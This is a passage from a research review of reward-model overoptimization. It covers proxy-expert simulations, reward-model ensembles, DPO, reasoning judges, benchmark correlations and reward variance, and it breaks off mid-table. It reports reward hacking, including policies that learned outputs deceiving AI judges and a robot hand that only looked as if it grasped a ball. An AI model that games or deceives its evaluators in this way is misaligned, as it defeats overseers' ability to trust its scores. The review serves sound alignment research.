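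Ties were common here too. Llama 3.3 70B gave the two answers different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had rated differently, so its accuracy was barely above chance. Set-ups that showed the judge all the answers to a task together, with worked examples, produced far fewer ties than those that scored answers one at a time.

For one fine-tuned judge, that change of format raised pair accuracy from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between its average score for each task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The judge became better at choosing among answers but worse at identifying which tasks the AI did well. The same reversal appeared on a second set of tasks.

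Lyu and Thompson had only one rating per answer, so they can't separate the judge's errors from the worker's, and they measured agreement on pairs without computing recovery. Medical studies use more specialised graders but often don't measure how well a judge chooses among answers to the same prompt. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) tested the ranking of whole models. Its AI judges repeated specialists' head-to-head comparisons and generally agreed with them about which model was best, but not about the order of the rest. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported correlations between judge and expert scores, with a median of 0.69. Unless differences between prompts are separated from differences between answers to the same prompt, a judge with that correlation could be like GPT-5.2, which recovered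 most of the possible gain, or like GPT-4.1-mini on fresh samples, which recovered almost none.

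## Simulations in which a reward model stands in for the expert

An audit of stored answers can show how well an overseer chooses among a few candidates, but not what happens when a policy trains against that overseer for thousands of steps. That requires expert scores for a huge number of new outputs, more than people can supply. Many researchers therefore replace the expert with a large reward model, as follows:

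1. The policy writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and the large reward model (the stand-in expert) labels the better answer in each pair.
2. Smaller reward models learn from these labels and become the overseers.
3. The researchers select the policy's outputs, or train the policy, using an overseer's scores.
4. The stand-in expert scores the resulting outputs.

The stand-in expert's score counts as the true quality, so the researchers can measure quality for any output and at any strength of selection.

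### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments

Gao and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in 2022. Their stand-in expert was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The overseers, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of the pairs, and the researchers kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each overseer, using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

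With both methods, the expert score first rose and then fell. If d is the KL distance from the starting policy, these curves fit the gain in expert score:

best-of-n: gain = √d × (α − β√d)

reinforcement learning: gain = √d × (α − β log √d)

In both curves, α determines how steep the early climb is and β determines how soon it turns into a decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at √d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL distance. Halving β therefore doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL distance at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at √d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance.

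The best-of-n curve has the same form as the two-term law that Choi and colleagues later derived for gentle selection, with α in place of A and −β in place of B. Gao and colleagues fitted it to much stronger selection. They chose the formula after seeing results up to best-of-1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to best-of-60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't hold for very small distances, because its slope at zero is infinite.

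Larger overseers gave better results. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the overseer's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and β shrank as the overseers grew. At a distance of 1 nat, log √d is zero, so the fitted gain is α for every size. Larger overseers have an advantage only beyond that distance, where the expert score keeps rising for longer.

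Overseers also needed enough training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, overseers of every size did little better than guessing. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Beyond about 2,000, more data raised the expert score and reduced overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data as tidy as the one for size.

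A larger policy did not exploit the overseer more than a smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But its expert score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between the overseer's score and the expert score was nearly the same.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but its expert score at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. The overseer's score at that distance was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

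They also used the fitted curve to estimate how much replacing the overseer during training would help. Suppose developers divide a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the values of √d add up across stages, the final expert score rises by β√d × log k. Going from one stage to two then adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the gains from repeated retraining as diminishing.

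### Weak evidence for an overall measure

One of Gao and colleagues' results favours judging overseers by an overall measure, their validation loss on the pairs kept for testing. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the overseer gave to the expert's choice, so lower is better and guessing gives a loss of about 0.69. The loss gives no special weight to top-scored outputs.

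Gao and colleagues guessed that two overseers with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, even if one was a large model trained on little data and the other a small model trained on a lot. They compared validation loss with the expert score at best-of-1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for this. Half of the winners in best-of-1,000 come from the top 0.07% of the overseer's ranking. If validation loss, which is averaged over ordinary pairs, predicts the quality of those winners, then errors at the top must largely rise and fall with errors elsewhere, and checking the top separately would add little.

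But the overseers in this test shared an architecture and a source of labels, and differed only in size and amount of data, so they may have made the same kinds of mistakes at different rates. A developer choosing between overseers built in different ways can't assume that they make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues tested how well pairwise accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, each with a different share of flipped labels, which gave 90 pairings of an expert with an overseer. They measured accuracy on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They then optimised a policy against each overseer, using best-of-1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty, and divided the gain in expert score by the gain from optimising against the expert directly.

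The Spearman (rank) correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the result, but overseers with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. One reason accuracy can't fully predict the result is that it is symmetrical. If reward model A agrees with reward model B on 80% of pairs, then B agrees with A on 80%. The results of optimisation, however, depended on which of the two was the overseer and which was the expert.

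Wen and colleagues then asked which pairs of answers make the best test. They ranked many answers to each prompt by expert score, divided them into groups by rank, and built test sets from different combinations of groups. For PPO, accuracy predicted the result best when each pair contained a high-ranked and a middle-ranked answer. For best-of-n, it predicted the result best when each pair contained a middle-ranked and a low-ranked answer.

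Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of optimisation. In their view, PPO pushes the policy further towards answers that the expert ranks highly, so accuracy on good answers matters more. This supports the weak form of the claim about top-scored outputs and is in the direction predicted by Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

These results do not support the strong claim that an overseer needs to be accurate only among the best outputs. The most informative pairs for best-of-n included no high-ranked answers. Even for PPO, the best pairs compared high-ranked answers with middling ones, not with one another.

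The explanation also seems incomplete, because best-of-1,280 is strong selection. Half of its winners come from the top 0.05% of the overseer's ranking. But Wen and colleagues grouped the answers by the expert's ranking, which differs from the overseer's. Best-of-n fails badly when the overseer ranks a poor answer at the top, and a test on answers the expert ranked low checks whether the overseer recognises them as poor. This could explain why such pairs were informative, although the experiment did not test it.

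A further experiment varied the KL penalty in PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. Overall accuracy should predict the result better when selection is gentler, so the increase fits the weak form. However, the main experiment also used no penalty and found a correlation of 0.61, well above 0.48, so part of the increase could be noise. The most accurate overseer also became less likely to produce the best policy as the penalty grew.

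### More answers per prompt

RewardBench has two answers per prompt. Wen and colleagues built new test sets with five, which let them compare measures that focus on the top answer with measures that use the whole ranking. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the result of optimisation.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
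| Pairwise accuracy, five answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Within-prompt correlation, five answers | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Recovery, five answers | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reciprocal expert rank of the overseer's pick, five answers | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| NDCG, five answers | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Using five answers instead of two helped slightly, but focusing on the top answer did not. Recovery and the reciprocal rank, which depend only on the overseer's first choice, predicted the results about as well as the within-prompt correlation did. When the researchers sampled new answers and repeated the test, the figures typically changed by 0.01 to 0.05, which is as large as most of the differences in the table.

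This is a limited test of top-focused measures, since the best of five answers is far from the top of a ranking of 1,280. But it suggests that with only a handful of answers, such a measure is little better than a correlation. For best-of-n, none of the new test sets matched the 0.75 from RewardBench's pairs, whose answers came from several models.

With the total number of answers fixed, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But ranking five answers takes more labelling work than ranking two, because it requires more comparisons. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who made mistakes, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n, but when that number was small, adding more answers soon stopped helping. For PPO, extra answers made no significant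 difference.

### Ensembles of reward models

If an overseer's worst errors are specific to one reward model, a second reward model may catch them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a stand-in expert of 7 billion parameters and overseers of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same labels. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human annotators disagree with each other.

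They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Best-of-n with n up to 12,500 caused no overoptimization when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. The average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. For overseers of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final expert score above that of a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

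One member's mistake can raise an ensemble's average score without raising its lowest score. If four members give an answer 0.2 and the fifth gives it 5, the average is 1.16 and the lowest score is 0.2. If each member independently overrated a random 1% of answers, all five would overrate the same answer only once in ten billion. But real ensemble members share a pretrained model and training labels, so they also share many errors, and no way of combining their scores can remove an error that all five make.

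In PPO, using the lowest score from several reward models or penalizing their disagreement reduced overoptimization, but neither eliminated it without a KL penalty. A small KL penalty of 0.01 was enough and didn't lower quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final expert score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the average score, but rose by only about 20% when the reward included the disagreement penalty. Training on the average therefore moved the policy towards outputs that some of the models overrated, which would have been hard to predict from the models' agreement on ordinary outputs.

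### Direct preference methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they use no separate reward model. They tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the training pairs came from human preference data and GPT-4 judged the results.

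As the researchers let the policies move further from their starting point, the policies' win rates against the dataset's reference summaries rose and then fell. With the loosest limits, the policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest policies declined most. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in √d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

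These methods have an implicit overseer. DPO in effect scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability, so researchers can check how often the better answer in a pair has the higher score. Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relation between this accuracy and the quality of a policy's summaries when they compared policies of the same size.

They say the problem arises because many different policies fit the training pairs equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains one label preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is then lowest for any policy that treats the first two answers alike. Such a policy can split all the probability between them or give nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody has rated, and its accuracy on the rated pairs is the same either way.

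### Repetitions with newer models

Aouad and colleagues have since filled a gap that Gao and colleagues left about training data. As the training data grew from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the best expert score that selection could reach followed the same square-root-of-logarithm pattern as their upper bound. If the pattern continued, a second 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only about 77% as much as the first. The formula still fitted reasonably well, with an R² of about 0.95, when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest overseers, a plain logarithm fitted equally well. These scores are peaks over n up to 8,192, and the researchers used the expert's scores to find them.

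Two studies from 2026 replaced the reward models with AI judges, some of which reason in writing before giving a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their stand-in expert was a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from its labels and then chose between pairs of new stories throughout each policy's training.

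At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the expert more often on a fixed test. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the expert gave higher ratings to the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately. The average gap at the peak was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two thirds of head-to-head comparisons. Within a single training run for a reasoning judge, a version that was 79.2% accurate also trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

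Some of their results differ from those of the older experiments. Under reasoning judges, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked after about 130 training steps and one with 4 billion after about 320, whereas policy size barely affected where the peak fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With a judge that answered immediately, loosening the limit on how far the policy could move kept helping over the range they tested, but it eventually did harm in the direct methods that Rafailov and colleagues studied, which reuse a fixed set of pairs.

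Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They used gpt-oss-120b as the stand-in expert and judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Training policies on judges that didn't reason led to overoptimization, while policies trained on reasoning judges kept high scores from the expert. On a fixed test, the two kinds of judge had agreed with the expert about equally often.

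The two studies can be reconciled if an overseer does better when it resembles the stand-in expert. The expert in the story-writing study answered immediately, while gpt-oss-120b reasons first. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges worked well only if they had learned from the expert's own written reasoning. Raychev and colleagues similarly suggest that their expert and the judges that answered immediately may share preferences inherited from their original models. They had a different, larger model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, and it preferred those from training with the judges that answered immediately in only 42 of 80 cases, barely more than half.

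### What a stand-in expert cannot show about people

These simulations treat the stand-in expert's score as correct by definition, even when it is plainly wrong. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the expert scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a muddled answer about a tornado, which the overseer scored at 0.90 and the expert at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, which the expert scored at 0.55, so the simulation counts it as an improvement on "A sponge".

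Strong optimisation can produce outputs that the expert itself wrongly scores highly. Liu and colleagues found that the policies trained on reasoning judges had earned their high expert scores by writing outputs that deceive AI judges. These outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. One such policy, with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate the overseer.

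An expert that judges one output at a time can also miss faults that appear only across many outputs. One of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line.

Human experts introduce a second source of error, because the labels they give can differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their experiments. They cite an earlier project in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but the hand learned only to look as if it was grasping it. A simulation measures how far an overseer departs from its labels, so it cannot show when the labels themselves reward appearances.

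The noise that researchers add to the labels doesn't reproduce human error either. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and Aouad and colleagues made flips more likely when two answers were close in quality. Neither kind of noise favours a particular sort of bad answer, so its effect tends to average out as the number of comparisons grows. If people consistently prefer answers that sound confident, more comparisons will teach the overseer that preference more accurately, and the policy can then exploit it.

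## Comparing overseers' measured accuracy with the models trained on them

A simulation can't show whether people would like the resulting models. To find out, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of a language model, each on a different publicly available reward model, and had people vote on the results. They then checked which of 12 measurements of the reward models would have predicted the votes. Later studies made similar comparisons with other outcomes, such as the share of mathematics problems solved.

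### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the preferred answer in a training pair, and a randomly chosen one became the rejected answer. Frick and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written them. Their votes gave each model an Arena score, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons.

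Seven of the 12 measurements came from 16,038 earlier votes by Chatbot Arena visitors on answers from 20 language models. The other five came from questions with checkable answers and included the best-of-k measures. The table shows three of the 12, and the first two are for prompts classed as hard.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs people voted on | Spearman correlation, ranking 20 language models | Average best-of-k score | Arena score after training |
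|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.650 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 0.579 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.573 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.597 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.567 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.566 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.547 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.598 | 1173 |
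| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 0.574 | 1172 |

The policy scored 1178 before training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used a reward model's result on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

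The Spearman correlation had almost no relation to the outcome. It measures how closely a reward model's ranking of the 20 language models matches the voters' ranking, so mistakes about individual answers can cancel out over thousands of prompts. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the language models best but was the least accurate on individual pairs, and training on it did not help. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary of the project, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest choosing an overseer by accuracy for training and by Spearman correlation for ranking models.

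The best-of-k measures predicted the votes less well than accuracy did. This is surprising if errors on the top-scored answers matter most, because every preferred answer in the training data was a reward model's top pick out of 16. Frick and colleagues suggest that these measures matter less for DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, and may be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

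The comparison also varies both the measure and the type of data. The best-of-k measures came from questions with checkable answers, while the most predictive accuracy figure came from votes like those that determined the Arena scores. On the checkable questions alone, the published scores show that best-of-k has a correlation of 0.59 with the Arena scores and pairwise accuracy has one of 0.60. Leaving out Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model, lowers these to 0.28 and 0.33. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a top-focused measure, but it is weak evidence against one.

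### High scorers on RewardBench

Among these nine reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used test, correlated with worse results after training. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, which leaves little variation for the test to explain. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the test.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found some support for both explanations in *RewardBench 2*. They trained 17 reward models of widely varying quality and compared their scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and three other tests. RewardBench's correlations with the other tests were between 0.94 and 0.98. But RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less about other developers' models, which Malik and colleagues take as a possible sign that those models were tuned to the older test. A test can therefore separate good reward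 models from bad ones without helping to choose among the best.

### RewardBench 2 and reinforcement learning

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the score is top-1 accuracy on sets of one good answer and three bad ones. The sixth domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a reward model should prefer every correct answer to every incorrect one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

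Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. Their average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all the candidates, whereas the benchmark's answers came from 20 models and some human writers. A top-1 measure such as RewardBench 2 can therefore predict selection among at least 16 candidates well, even when its answers come from other sources.

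The same policy was trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark did about equally well. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training and about 60 after the better runs, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO.

The plateau may partly reflect how Malik and colleagues reported their results. For each reward model, they took the best checkpoint from several training settings. If a policy improved and then declined because of false positives among the top-scored outputs, they would have reported the peak. Their results therefore describe what a developer can achieve with an answer key that shows when to stop training. Without an answer key, the differences between reward models could be larger.

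Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much worse policies than the plateau would suggest. The largest drop came when the reward model and the policy had different lineages, for example when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained the Tulu policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu share a base model, but different organisations trained them further. Policies were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the lineage effect.

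The mismatch did much less harm in best-of-16, where benchmark scores still predicted the results. Best-of-16 used answers from the starting policy, so the mismatched reward models could apparently rank those answers well enough. PPO may have later moved the policy towards outputs that these reward models misjudged, or their scores may have given PPO a poor learning signal from the start. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

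In Frick and colleagues' experiment, sharing a lineage with the policy was neither necessary nor sufficient for an overseer to improve it. InternLM2-7B improved a Llama policy despite coming from another model family, while Skywork-Llama-8B, built on the same Llama model as the policy, did not. The experiment used DPO, in which the policy doesn't generate new answers during training, and lineage may matter less in that setting.

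Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Which tests track overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied how the design of a reward model test affects what it predicts. They used 14 reward models to select among up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. For each reward model, they plotted two curves against the square root of the KL distance, one for the model's own score and one for the share of selected solutions that were correct. Their measure of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the curves divided by the area under the correctness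 curve. A γ of zero means the two curves coincide.

Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 scored solutions, so Kim and colleagues looked for tests that would predict γ with less scoring. They compared 16 designs, varying the source of the correct and incorrect solutions, the number of each, and the scoring rule. A strict rule gives credit only if every correct solution outscores every incorrect one, while a pairwise rule uses pairwise accuracy, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. The table shows r², the squared correlation between test results and γ, for a policy specialised in mathematics.

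| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring rule | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from an early GPT-4 | Pairwise | 0.03 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from an early GPT-4 | Pairwise | 0.18 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from varied models | Pairwise | 0.82 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from varied models | Pairwise | 0.85 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from varied models | Strict | 0.94 |
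| 3, from varied models | 3, from varied models | Pairwise | 0.89 |
| 3, from varied models | 3, from varied models | Strict | 0.94 |

The first row describes the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. Its human-written solutions are short, averaging 219 tokens, while the incorrect ones tend to be long, so a reward model can pass by preferring short answers. One small reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 95% on this test but only 20% after Kim and colleagues replaced the human solutions with GPT-4o's longer versions. Most of the improvement in the table comes from removing such giveaways and using errors from varied models. Moving from a pairwise rule to a strict one adds less.

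How well each rule predicted results depended on the optimisation method. With three correct and three incorrect solutions, the strict rule had an r² of 0.94 with best-of-64 results across the 14 reward models, compared with 0.87 for the pairwise rule. For PPO, which Kim and colleagues ran with only ten of the reward models, the r² was 0.74 for the strict rule and 0.83 for the pairwise rule.

A strict rule is better at detecting the single overrated wrong solution that can make best-of-64 fail. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on an exact ranking. The weak form of the claim about top-scored outputs would also predict this pattern if PPO had moved the policy less than best-of-64 did.

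But the PPO results are too similar to settle the matter. The trained policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems, each with a margin of error of about 4 points, while best-of-64 results ranged from 26% to 56%. With a second policy and nine reward models, the published scores give an r² with PPO of 0.78 for the strict rule and 0.82 for the pairwise one, a difference only about half as large.

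Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test only to match γ, and recommend using γ to check a test instead. Up to a point, designs that tracked γ more closely also predicted PPO results better, but the designs that tracked it most closely predicted them less well. Since γ is derived from best-of-n, a test that matches it perfectly may be fitted to best-of-n in particular. This also partly explains why γ is closely related to best-of-64 results.

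### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

An overseer's accuracy can fail to predict the result of reinforcement learning even if the overseer makes no errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They measure the spread of these scores by reward variance, which is their variance over the policy's outputs to one prompt.

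In the simplest case, a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the answer that scores above average, at a rate proportional to how far above average it scores. Suppose one reward model scores the better answer 1 and the worse answer 0, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but without a KL penalty, training with the second takes 50 times as many small, equally sized steps to raise the better answer's probability from 50% to 90%.

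For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expert score by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This is because when V is small, the training objective is nearly flat and can't steepen quickly as the policy changes.

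They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The faster reward model gives one good output a much higher score than all the others. It is wrong about nearly everything except which output to put on top, much like the overseers in *Chasing the Tail* that reverse the bottom of the ranking. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely outputs but not to another's.

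Low reward variance and false positives among the top-scored outputs need different remedies. When variance is low, the overseer's score and the expert score both rise slowly, and more training helps. In the ideal solution with a KL penalty, dividing the differences between scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by ten, so the overseer applies weaker selection. More training makes the policy worse if the top-scored outputs include false positives. A developer can measure reward variance without expert labels, but needs them to find false positives.

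Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so low variance does no harm there unless it produces ties. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. For the same reason, low variance can't explain Frick and colleagues' results, because their DPO pairs also depended only on the order. It could still explain the PPO results of Malik and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues.

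### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as the expert and trained five smaller ones on its labels. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own outputs; the rest came from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but slow overseer by shrinking the gaps between the expert's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each set of scores.

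| Overseer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed expert scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Expert scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in expert score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of reward variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training with some of the smaller reward models improved the policy faster than training directly on the expert's scores. But the expert score then levelled off sooner with the smaller reward models, and it could fall.

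These correlations are weaker evidence against accuracy than they appear. Among the five trained reward models, the correlation between variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs is above 0.99, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on including the overseer with compressed scores, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to train with. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. The experiment shows that low variance can slow training, but not how often it does so with ordinary reward models.

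In a second experiment, they trained several policies on four public reward models. The reward model that gave the best result changed from policy to policy, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, which makes a policy learn quickly whether or not the reward model is accurate. Policies trained on it gained the most on its own score but were not the best, because it was inaccurate.

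### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They saved reward models at different stages of training, with accuracies from 44% to 77%. They used these to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions. Separate reward models rated the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policy on all three qualities came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

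Reward variance could explain some of this. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained the smallest policy, the best teacher's rewards varied more than the most accurate reward model's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. They measured variation over a training run rather than among a policy's answers to one prompt, so their results test Razin and colleagues' theory only loosely. Chen, Zhu and colleagues themselves suspect that policies trained on very accurate reward models overfit.

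The result may also come partly from how success was measured. The reward models that rated the final answers were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best overseers they were used to evaluate. Choosing the best policy from many reward models and training lengths also favours lucky results. If several reward models, including the most accurate, were equally good for training, one of the others would usually come first by chance. Training stopped whenever the policy moved too far from its starting point, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened under stronger optimisation.

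### One ranking with two very different scores

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models recognise which answer suits a particular user. They compared the benchmark's ranking of six reward models with the quality of the answers each one chose in best-of-16 sampling. The agreement was 0.92 by NDCG but 0.26 by Spearman correlation.

| Reward model | Rank by benchmark accuracy | Rank by best-of-16 result |
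|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 |

Here NDCG scores a ranking of reward models, not of answers. The version Ma and colleagues used gives the best reward model a value of 63, the second 31, and the others 15, 7, 3 and 1. A ranking that puts the best model first therefore scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. A random order scores 0.70 on average, about the same as the two older benchmarks Ma and colleagues used for comparison (0.66 and 0.70).

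The Spearman correlation weights every position equally, so it reflects the large error in the benchmark's ranking of InternLM2-1.8B. This reward model was the least accurate, at about 54%, but came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. A random ordering of six reward models would have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time. Without InternLM2-7B, the correlation among the other five is −0.30.

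For a developer who only wants to pick the best reward model, NDCG is the more relevant statistic. The benchmark ranked the best of the six first, though a random guess would do so one time in six. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly 1,000 pairs in each of three subject areas. That makes the accuracy figures precise, but six reward models are still a small sample for testing whether accuracy predicts results.

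### The number of reward models

The same limitation applies to most of these studies. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for their main correlations, calculated with a standard formula that treats the reward models as a random sample. The correlations for Kim and colleagues are the square roots of the r² values for the first policy.

| Study and measurement | Outcome | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
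|---|---|---|---|---|
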